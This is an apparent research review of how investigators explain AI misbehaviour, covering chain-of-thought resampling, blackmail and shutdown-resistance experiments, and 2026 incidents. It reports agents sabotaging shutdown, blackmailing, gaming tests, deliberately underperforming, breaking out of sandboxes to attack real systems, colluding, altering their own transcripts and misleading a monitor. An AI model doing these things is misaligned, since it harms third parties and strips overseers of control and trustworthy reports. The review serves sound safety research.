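The model may simply write the same idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept removing an idea until it stayed away, and they call the number of removals its resilience. They then measured its effect only in continuations from which it was entirely absent:

importance = Σ p(a) × log(p(a) / q(a))

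Here p(a) is the share of continuations that end in outcome a without the idea, and q(a) is the share with the original sentence. The sum runs over six outcomes, from explicit blackmail to acceptance. If there were only two outcomes, a fall in blackmail from 80% to 77% would give an importance of about 0.003.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. They also had the lowest resilience, disappearing after one to four removals. Sentences in which the model formed a plan had more influence. Macar and colleagues conclude that the sentences about self-preservation are more like rationalisations than causes.

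This is good evidence about the sentences but weaker about the motive. The threat of shutdown could influence a model that never writes about survival, and removing a sentence leaves the threat in the prompt. To test whether the threat matters, an analyst has to remove it from the prompt.

Researchers often insert their own sentences into a model's chain of thought, for example to express doubt about blackmail. Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences, and sentences copied from other chains of thought, hardly changed the outcome. The effects were much larger when they sampled many continuations from the model and kept one that expressed the intended idea. For some kinds of sentence, blackmail fell by up to 100%. The handwritten sentences often didn't fit the surrounding text, and the model ignored or quickly overrode them. An idea may therefore still matter even if a handwritten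 sentence expressing it has no effect.

In another of Aditya and Gerson's scenarios, a stated reason did have an effect. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model, deceived people partly to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had written for it. According to a reader's comment on their post, deception fell from 46.9% to 33% when they resampled without sentences about the model's identity. Wanting to be consistent seems to explain some of the deception, but most of it remained.

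### Mistakes and misalignment

Model forensics investigates why a model took a worrying action. The central distinction in *If we had a misalignment warning shot* is between misalignment, in which the model knows that an action violates the user's intent and takes it anyway, and a mistake, in which the model causes harm without realising it.

The paper behind that post, *Model Incrimination*, applies the two steps of reading and editing to six practice environments. In one, Kimi K2 Thinking has to add an automatic check to a code library and then save a small file. The library already contains many errors, so the new check blocks the file. The model is instructed to fix the errors, but in 13% of runs it works around them instead. Its chain of thought often includes complaints that fixing them would be a lot of work.

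The investigators first tested whether the model was avoiding effort or had misunderstood the task. If it was avoiding effort, it should take fewer shortcuts when there are fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it thought it was supposed to leave the errors alone, it should sometimes recommend leaving them alone when asked about the same situation in the third person, and it never did. These results support the explanation that the model was avoiding effort.

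The investigators then tested whether the model knew that the user would disapprove. They let it choose how broadly someone would review its work; a narrow review would miss the shortcut. A model trying to hide its shortcuts should choose the narrow review more often after cheating than after honest work. Kimi never did, but the investigators caution that it may have suspected a test, found the choice confusing, or known it was doing wrong without being willing to cover it up. They conclude that they have no substantial evidence of misalignment but could easily be wrong.

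The post advises analysts to change their minds very little when a prediction fails, because the experiment may have been badly designed. Analysts who always followed this advice could keep a favourite explanation whatever the results. A positive control reduces this risk. In the review test, for instance, the investigators could include a model known to hide its shortcuts. If that model didn't choose the narrow review either, they could conclude nothing about Kimi from the test.

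The post also lists ten worrying behaviours for which investigators found benign explanations. Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results when the real ones contained planted defamation about Anthropic, apparently because it interpreted them as an attack and had learned to ignore such attacks. DeepSeek R1 did badly on a mathematics test after reading that a high score would affect its deployment. It often interpreted this statement as an instruction to underperform. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote the answers to its test problems into a prompt it was meant to improve, but stopped when it had to note after each turn whether it was at risk of doing so.

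A benign explanation survived in all ten cases, but the post chose these cases to show that such explanations exist, so we cannot use them to estimate what share of worrying behaviour is benign. "Benign" also covers a wide range. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview's drive to finish the task outweighed the risk, so it took aggressive steps that users would not have endorsed. If it knew that users would object, its conduct would count as misalignment under the post's own definition. In another case, Hopman and colleagues removed an instruction telling Claude Opus 4.1 to consider what its situation implied for its ability to pursue its goals. Blackmail fell from 86% to 18%, so the instruction mattered a great deal, but the remaining 18% is unexplained. *Model Incrimination* itself reports that reward hacking is strategic in the most advanced models, though not in weaker ones.

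A fairer test of the method would also include models that misbehave deliberately. The post proposes building two models that take the same bad action, one deliberately and one by mistake, and asking investigators to write a report that incriminates only the first. Success would show that the method can detect deliberate misbehavior as well as find innocent explanations.

### The shutdown dispute

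In the debate over shutdown resistance, two teams tested the same behaviour. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research reported an experiment in which models worked through a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message saying that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Some models, most often OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown and carried on. A few did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Many readers took this as a sign of self-preservation.

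Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda proposed a simpler explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. The model had been told to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would stop it from finishing, and they suggested that it didn't know which instruction took priority. They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five versions of it.

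| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No instruction about precedence, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

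They counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including harmless exploration, so the first row doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown 93% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run of the last three versions, with 500 runs each.

The last two rows are the most informative about survival. The model did not resist more when it faced being wiped, and it did not resist after finishing its work. A model that valued its own survival should have done both. The results fit a model that was trying to complete its task, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda see them more as evidence of accident risk than of misalignment.

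Their explanation in terms of ambiguity is less well supported, because the edit changed two things at once. The instruction about precedence also clarified how to comply, since Gemini had sometimes stopped acting altogether, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. Seeing no failures in 1,000 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work everywhere.

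Palisade had meanwhile tested clearer instructions in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, making the wording firmer step by step. The firmest version told the model to allow shutdown even with the task unfinished, and added, "This should take priority over literally any other instruction." Resistance fell, but OpenAI's reasoning models continued to resist. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's prompts in its own environment and found that they worked less well than DeepMind's wording. Rajamanoharan and Nanda take this as further proof that models are sensitive to how people phrase instructions. But it is hard to call Palisade's sentence ambiguous, so a model can be sensitive to wording even when the meaning is clear.

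The original researchers then extended the experiment to thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports that some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. The models differed greatly, and clearer or stronger instructions changed their behaviour. To the researchers' surprise, models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which rank above anything the user types (*The Law of Stop*, 2026). If the models had only been unsure which instruction took priority, moving this one to the system prompt should have made them more likely to obey it.

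Both sides' results fit the idea that models resist shutdown in order to finish the task, as the title of Schlatter and colleagues' paper suggests. The two sides still disagree about how worrying that is. In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, one reader argued that a model which avoids shutdown to finish a task is already following the reasoning that safety researchers fear. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay switched on, which is called instrumental convergence. On this view, explicit instructions only outweigh that reasoning for now. A reply from the DeepMind side distinguished a narrow form, in which the model tries to finish the task it has just been given, from a general tendency to preserve itself that comes from training. The narrow form is enough to explain the results, though they don't rule out the general one. Researchers could test for the general form by training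 a goal into a model, then ordering a shutdown that conflicts with the goal, with no instruction in the prompt to pursue it.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but suggests that most of the results for twelve of the models could be evidence against widespread resistance. It also questions whether resistance in a maths exercise implies resistance that would cause a catastrophe. Other scenarios give lower rates than Palisade's highest. *The Law of Stop* cites a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios in which resisting shutdown was among the least common misaligned motives, at roughly 16%. A one-week replication published by BlueDot proposes keeping Google DeepMind's clarified instructions and testing whether higher stakes or a different kind of shutdown bring the resistance back.

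### Can a model's own account be trusted?

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reviews such experiments and reports that models frequently switched to the hinted answer but acknowledged the hint in only 20–30% of cases.

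Macar and colleagues investigated how a hint affects a model's answer when the model doesn't mention it. They gave a small version of DeepSeek R1 questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and chose 40 questions on which a wrong hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they took one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted its first sentence under the same question without the hint, let the model continue 100 times and recorded the answers. Then they did the same with the first two sentences, the first three and so on.

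The more of the hinted reasoning Macar and colleagues transplanted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, even though it had never seen the hint. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The hint had slightly biased many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted reasoning. They call this "nudged reasoning". Someone reading the text might find nothing wrong with any single step, which makes this influence hard to detect without resampling.

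Models are also unreliable when they describe what they would do. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) compares what models chose in 200 written dilemmas with what they did in 120 programming episodes where one test contradicted the rest of the task. Gemini 3.6 Flash chose a shortcut in 2 of the dilemmas but cheated in all 120 episodes. Kimi K3 chose no shortcuts in the dilemmas but cheated in 83 episodes. The experimenters added these two models after registering their plan, so they use the pooled estimates that include them only to check the main results. The gaps are still far too large to be chance.

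The two models gave very different accounts of the same kind of cheating. Gemini typically added a line that returned the expected value for the exact case in the test, then reported that all tests passed. It never explained the conflict. In 70 of the 83 episodes where Kimi cheated, it described the conflict openly and suggested that the team fix the test. An assessor who looked only at the code would have missed this difference, so a model's account can be useful even when the model behaves badly.

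The framing of the question also matters. In one of Aditya and Gerson's scenarios, Kimi K2 Thinking read a file containing a secret number. According to the same reader's comment, the model called this legitimate 80% of the time when asked about it as its own action, but never when asked about it as someone else's. The model could evidently recognise the problem, but its judgement of its own run didn't reflect that. Aditya and Gerson found a milder form of this unreliability in the investor email, where Kimi K2.5 cited many motives at once and the one it cited most often did not have the largest effect.

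A model's statements about being tested need particular care, because its belief that it is being tested is a standard rival explanation for its behaviour. Lynch and colleagues found that models attempted blackmail more often when they treated the scenario as real in their reasoning. In the investor email experiment, Kimi K2.5 behaved almost identically whether or not it mentioned a test. In runs where Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't comply with the shutdown message at once, it considered whether the message was part of the challenge 33% of the time, or 89% when it had been told in advance to allow shutdown. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites Lindner and colleagues, who found Gemini models that recognised a test for a particular bad action and deliberately took that action.

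Most of these comparisons are observational because they sort runs by what the model happened to write. A model may be more likely to mention a test in a run that is unusual for other reasons. The statement can also be wrong or convenient. Claude Mythos 5, for example, insisted that it was in a simulation, although Anthropic found that it had clear evidence that it was on the real internet. A better experiment would vary how realistic the scenario is and measure the model's behaviour.

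Models' descriptions of themselves are sometimes accurate. Researchers can make a model broadly harmful by training it on a narrow set of bad examples, then reverse the change with more training. *Emergently Misaligned Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness* (2026) reports that models described themselves as more harmful after the first training and less harmful after the second, though the prompts contained no examples of their behaviour. A model might therefore describe its general tendencies fairly well but still be wrong about why it took a particular action.

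Other researchers are studying when a chain of thought can be trusted. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) offers measures that take little compute and checks them on models trained to have a particular fault, such as writing meaningless filler while computing the answer internally. Reading a model's internal activity instead hasn't helped much so far. In the experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, agents with tools for reading this activity predicted the effects of prompt edits no better than agents that had only the transcript. Training a model to predict how edits would change its own behaviour was more promising, because the skill carried over to new settings. An analyst can check this kind of self-report by making the edit.

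Even an unfaithful chain of thought gives investigators ideas. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a system that could perfectly answer yes-or-no questions about a model would not replace the chain of thought, because investigators need it to work out what to ask. For example, when Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results, few people would have thought to ask whether the model believed it was under attack.

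### Lessons from ape language research

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compare research on AI "scheming" with the attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. They define scheming as the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers who had raised apes like children collected such anecdotes and rarely asked how often the same signs came up by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs of repeated requests for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

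Summerfield and colleagues see similar mistakes in work on scheming. A striking excerpt from a chain of thought is an anecdote unless the researchers also report how often such text appears and what happens in a control condition. In one study, the prompt told models to pursue a goal at all costs and that "nothing else matters", and some then disabled oversight to achieve it. Without a version that omits that wording, a reader can't tell whether the models had a goal of their own or were following instructions. Researchers who use words such as "scheming" assume an intention that the experiment was supposed to test. Summerfield and colleagues say they want better methods because the risk deserves to be taken seriously. UK AISI later added that researchers find these behaviours by searching for them, so nobody knows how common they are in ordinary use. Its *Propensity Inference* study was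 meant to address this problem.

The scenario designers replied that they were trying to find out what models might do under pressure. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Aengus Lynch describes closing off the agent's other options one by one until the harmful action was the best one left. If an agent emailed the chief executive for help, the designers put the chief executive on a plane. Lynch says he wanted a shocking demonstration to educate people about the risks, and that the model could always have accepted being replaced. His colleague Evan Hubinger wrote that they had prominently presented the work as a stress test, not as normal use. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected to being grouped with weaker studies, since Summerfield and colleagues had themselves credited his experiment with a strong control condition. Sören Mindermann, who co-wrote the blackmail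 study, wanted more training in experimental design but said the field would still need quick, less rigorous exploration.

The reply is convincing for claims about what a model can do. One blackmail message is enough to show that a model can send it, just as one real sentence from Nim would have been important. But the reply doesn't answer the criticism of claims about causes, which need controls however dramatic the behaviour is. Lynch's account of the design suggests an explanation to test, that agents resort to blackmail when they have no other option. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* reports that when Gomez gave agents an official channel for raising their concerns, blackmail across ten models fell from 38.73% to 1.21%. The agents' situation evidently mattered a great deal, although the channel may also have hinted at what the designers wanted.

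Scenario design has since moved towards the critics' position. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* recommends realistic settings in which nobody tells the model to misbehave and the model doesn't recognise a test. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* adds that the user's wishes should be clear and that the model should have a legitimate way to act. Anthropic's follow-up to the blackmail study uses the company's Petri tool to run a broad range of simulated workplaces where failures would plausibly do harm. The company also reports substantial progress in reducing misaligned behaviour in the original blackmail tests. Those tests have been public since 2025, so newer models may recognise them. Behaviour in unfamiliar scenarios is therefore better evidence of whether the underlying tendency has changed.

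## Investigations of real incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real people and organisations during several cybersecurity tests. Nobody had designed these situations to test explanations of the agents' behaviour, and some investigators had only one run to work from. Three investigations are detailed enough to read as case reports. Anthropic examined its own Claude models, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined one of its own tests, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's agents at the company's offices.

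### The withdrawn explanation

Anthropic's models were doing exercises in which an agent breaks into a practice target to retrieve secret text. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model broke into a stranger's system after its practice target shut down. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's.

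On 30 July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures. It said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Its evidence was that Claude regularly called the internet a simulation in its chain of thought. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew this explanation. It now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased towards concluding that the targets were simulated, despite considerable evidence against this, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* dates the new assessment to 9 September. The next day, Anthropic corrected its figures for how long the package had stayed online and how many systems the internal model had entered, but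 neither correction affects the explanation.

The new explanation combines biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing, with recklessness, in which it keeps trying to solve its task even when this could do harm. For Mythos 5, the main alternative explanation was still an honest mistake. Better evidence should have changed both what the model wrote and what it did if it was honestly mistaken, but might have changed only what it wrote if its talk of a simulation was an excuse.

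### Reading and questioning

The investigators relied most on reading the chain of thought alongside the model's actions. In nearly 1,900 actions, Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real. At one point it wrote that a website's bot defences smelled "like the REAL internet". In its next piece of reasoning, it wrote that uploading the package to the real repository would not be okay, and then that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. Five times it wrote that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real, but never just before a harmful action. The stated weakness of this method is that models don't write down everything that influences them.

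Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognised the evidence by showing separate copies of the model each result from the run in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the results to be probable signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only 1% that way. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%.

Some of that gap is reasonable. The instructions had told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, and the copies judged each result without that context. Suppose a model starts 99% sure it is in a simulation, and each result is four times as probable on the real internet. By Bayes' rule, one result raises the odds that the internet is real from 1:99 to 4:99, a probability of about 4%, so the model should still call the environment simulated. After five independent results, the odds are 4⁵:99, or 1,024:99, and the probability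 is 91%. A careful reasoner should therefore have changed its mind early in such a long run, unless it thought a single elaborate replica could explain all the results.

The investigators also stopped the transcript at many points, inserted a question from a person and sampled the model's answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package. Twice during the run, software condensed the transcript into a summary so that the model could continue. Acknowledgements fell to near zero after one summary and jumped to about 40% after the other. The internet was real throughout, so the answers evidently depended a good deal on how the model's history was presented to it.

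Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and 27% when the question was described as a private note that operators would not read. When it conceded a small chance of harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it took back the concession and insisted that everything was simulated, and in only 7% did it stop or scale down its actions. Anthropic argues that contradictory answers cannot all be honest reports of a belief. A more charitable explanation is that the model had no settled belief and made a new estimate each time it was asked. This fits Anthropic's caveat about the method, which is that "What's going on?" and "Are you connected to the real internet?" often drew different answers.

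### What the edits changed

Resampling can show whether a stated belief affects an agent's actions. The investigators edited what each model had just seen, been told or written, then reran the model from that point.

| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the package | Signs that the systems were real, or signs that they were simulated | Still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs |
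| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route |
| Internal research model | A fictitious company in place of the real one | Backed off in 0% of runs, compared with 5.5% |
| Internal research model | A statement at the start of its reasoning that the situation was real | Backed off in 100% of runs |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | Acted against the company in 67% of runs, compared with 69% |
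| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | Acted against it in 23% of runs, mostly by reading pages or data |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator that access was prohibited | Took no further action against it |

Signs that the target was real raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead as often as before. At an earlier point in the run, the rate of action outside the sandbox varied between 74% and 89% across the versions, with no significant effect. This is hard to reconcile with an honest mistake, because if the model had gone ahead because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it less likely to do so.

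The plain statement did stop Mythos 5 from following its original plan, so it was responding to at least some of what it was told. In 22% of runs, however, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead. A reminder that only the named systems were in scope also worked, but its effect faded quickly. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% when one of its own turns followed, and 40% when three did. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic calls this momentum and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents. But the added turns both move the reminder further back and give the model a record of having already ignored it.

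Opus 4.7's behaviour needed a different explanation, because the model had written that the website was real. When asked directly, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real and in 75% that the model was authorised to access the system. It assumed that the company had some arrangement with the organisers. Evidence that the company was real therefore gave it no new information, but evidence about permission removed its justification. The contrast between the two kinds of edit makes this the clearest causal result in the assessment. It also shows that the July explanation could not have covered all three incidents.

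The internal research model had looked the most responsible. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was in a replica, and later stopped when it recognised a real company's name. Resampling made that ending look lucky. The model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If every stretch of ten actions offered the same independent chance, the probability of stopping within 200 actions would be

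1 − 0.945²⁰ = 0.68

If the decisions are strongly correlated, a model that doesn't stop at first may never stop. Anthropic says it doesn't know how strongly correlated they are.

In another edit, the investigators tried to reduce the pressure to continue by giving the internal model a command for ending the task and promising not to penalise it if it gave a valid reason. When they resampled from the point where its practice target had disappeared, the model gave up within four turns every time. Not having a way to end the task may therefore have mattered as much as any belief about the internet.

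Resampling has two stated weaknesses. The edited scenes and the simulated replies from other systems don't perfectly match the original environment, and the model starts in the middle of a transcript that may already contain bad behaviour. If it does, that behaviour partly explains a high rate of harmful actions afterwards. Comparisons between edits are less affected, because every version starts with the same history.

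### Signs of unspoken doubt

The remaining method was to look for beliefs that the models did not write down. One tool turns a network's internal activity into a paragraph of ordinary language. Another measures how closely that activity resembles the activity that usually comes before a given word. When Mythos 5 was calling its environment simulated, activity associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of text positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The first tool's paragraphs contained signs of "this is real" for 44 of the 234 actions where the model had explicitly mentioned a simulation.

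Anthropic treats these results as weakly suggestive, because the first tool can make things up and the second gives only scores for single words. The same count from a run that really was simulated would help interpret the 44 cases. The first tool also described some of the model's answers as "building a justification for continuing", but the model was visibly writing such a justification at the time, so the description may only paraphrase the text. The case against the July explanation would be almost as strong without these results.

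Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and the answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is surprising, because Anthropic began the investigation by retracting a conclusion drawn from the chain of thought. The company also says it is most confident in comparisons between conditions, and the new explanation is based mainly on those comparisons.

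### Replication and the missing root cause

To see whether the behaviour was typical, the investigators built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, a difference far too large to be chance. Three older models had rates between 21% and 27%, so the results show that Mythos 5 was unusually bad, but not that each new model is better than the last.

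In every replication run with severe harm, Mythos 5 wrote that the whole environment was fake, or at least that the people in it were. Unlike in the incident, this was true, and an automated auditor was actively trying to draw out bad behaviour. The 82% therefore measures how readily Mythos 5 does harmful things in a scene it believes is fake, not how often it would mistake a real scene for a fake one.

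The search for a cause in training was inconclusive. Software flagged milder forms of biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes, most often the thought that the tests wouldn't check something. The rate did not rise during training, which suggests that training did not consistently reward this reasoning. About 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes contained the excuse that reckless or dishonest conduct was acceptable in a simulation. Many of these episodes came from faulty tasks with no available solution.

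In one comparison, Anthropic changed the training itself. It continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with a broader set of exercises that teach appropriate boundaries, for example by rewarding the model for accepting that a blocked task is impossible. On a ten-point scale where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the average was about 5.2 for the partly trained model, 2.8 for the version with more of these exercises, and 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic had left early versions of such exercises out of the released model's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It now calls this a mistake that probably contributed to the problem. The experiment shows that more of this training reduces biased reasoning. It does not show where the biased reasoning came from, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

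### The British test and motivated reasoning

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

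These numbers allow a comparison between models, which Anthropic's single Mythos 5 run does not. Seventeen of the actions came from nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and the other two came from one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. But most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and one agent left accounts and instructions on the internet that later agents found and used. The runs were therefore not independent, and the difference between the models is less certain than the counts suggest.

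AISI considered several explanations in August. The agent was persistent, the task was hard, the agent had open internet access, and nobody had told it not to deceive people. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led it to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. The faulty prompt cannot fully explain the behavior, because agents in other runs behaved the same way even though they had the instructions they needed. AISI did not claim to know what the model believed. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent wrote that GitHub, which hosts the project, was more likely to be "genuinely real", but still apparently concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

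AISI returned to the question on 23 October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. According to The Indian Express, researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether going ahead would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make it clearer that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then attacked anyway. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* adds that the model almost never considered the possible harm in its reasoning during the attacks.

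Asking the question separately was useful because a model that goes ahead might not see the harm. Mythos 5 could identify the harm when asked, but this knowledge had little influence on what it did when nobody asked.

AISI calls the pattern motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning biased towards conclusions that let the model continue with its approach. The main evidence is that Mythos 5 often wrongly concluded that real targets were simulated but never made the opposite mistake. If it had just been bad at telling the two apart, it should have made both kinds of error. If both kinds were equally likely, ten errors would all go the same way only about once in 500 times.

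A fixed expectation of being in a simulation would also produce one-sided errors, without any motive. Anthropic points out that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may default to that answer when they are uncertain. Researchers could test the two explanations by reversing the incentive, using a task that the model is allowed to continue only if the system is real, such as an urgent repair. A fixed expectation would still produce the answer "simulated", whereas motivated reasoning should produce "real". The shifts that Anthropic found within one run, and between public and private questions, are already some evidence that a fixed expectation was not the only cause.

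The two investigations of Mythos 5 seem to conflict on whether plain statements change the model's behavior. In Anthropic's experiment, one unambiguous line about the system stopped the original plan, while AISI's increasingly clear summaries did not reduce the attacks. The difference may come from timing. Anthropic added its line to the most recent result, before the model had committed to a course of action, whereas AISI put its information in a summary of one already under way. The effect of Anthropic's reminders also weakened within a few turns. Testing this explanation would require putting both kinds of statement at the same points in both transcripts.

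Anthropic published its own analysis of the British incident on the same day as AISI. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of reruns from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The 83% figure is close to the 82% from Anthropic's simulated exercise, but the two measure different things. The reruns measure how often the model takes one particular step from one particular point. For the other three models, they also test how each continues a transcript it didn't produce.

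The Indian Express reports that AISI found similar behaviour in other models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in a range of comparable scenarios. AISI cautions that all of its evidence comes from cybersecurity tests, and that models may act differently if they think they are being tested. It also says that the models' written reasoning alone cannot establish what drove their actions. Establishing that would take further experiments and more information about how the developers trained the models.

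### Why 700 agents attacked Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were working on a set of security tasks, and many had unintentionally been given impossible ones. They were supposed to be isolated from one another but found a way to exchange messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident during six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* answers seven questions agreed in advance, including how the agents had worked together and why they had joined the attack.

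They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts with the original chains of thought. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies and earlier incidents in training.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers to the tasks, which was the more obvious motive. The order of events supports this conclusion. The agents had little need to steal answers, because they had worked out how to produce the correct ones within hours of setting up the message board, days before the attack. But they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to learn how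 this check worked from records of other runs, which were stored at Hugging Face.

As far as the investigators understand, OpenAI had not implemented any such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks. Researchers could test the explanation by telling the same agents at the start that the scorer checks only the final answer. If the explanation is right, the agents should not attack, whereas agents with some broader wish to break into other companies' systems might still do so. To run this test, outside investigators would need access to the internal research model that, according to OpenAI, primarily drove the incident.

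Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but took part because they thought the group's research would be broadly useful and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% quickly joined. But these agents had already found the board, and usually were already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of what a typical one would have done.

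Agents had altered some of their own transcripts, though only on a small scale in the cases the investigators saw. The agents' written reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the scorer rather than people, but an investigator cannot assume that a transcript records everything as it happened if the agent could have altered it. A small part of the relevant activity was also missing from the data. After the investigators complained of gaps in an earlier set of transcripts, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a fuller set.

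OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general terms of the engagement. It allowed thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues had to paraphrase others. They state that, except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also disclose that some of their editing decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. Readers therefore have to take part of the evidence on trust.

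### AI assistants as investigators

No team could read all of this material without help. Wijk and colleagues say they had to delegate much of their analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents", using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The agents' most serious problem was the credulity that Wijk had complained about. People can also be misled. The three investigators at first thought a recurring word in the messages referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name.

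Anthropic measured the effect of this credulity by running one of its AI monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it took the model's talk of a simulation as evidence that the activity was permitted. When the investigators removed the chain of thought and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. But the same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had noticed the harm and written about it, so removing the reasoning would not always help. A prudent approach would be to have assistants assess each transcript with and without the reasoning, and have a person read the cases where the assessments differ.

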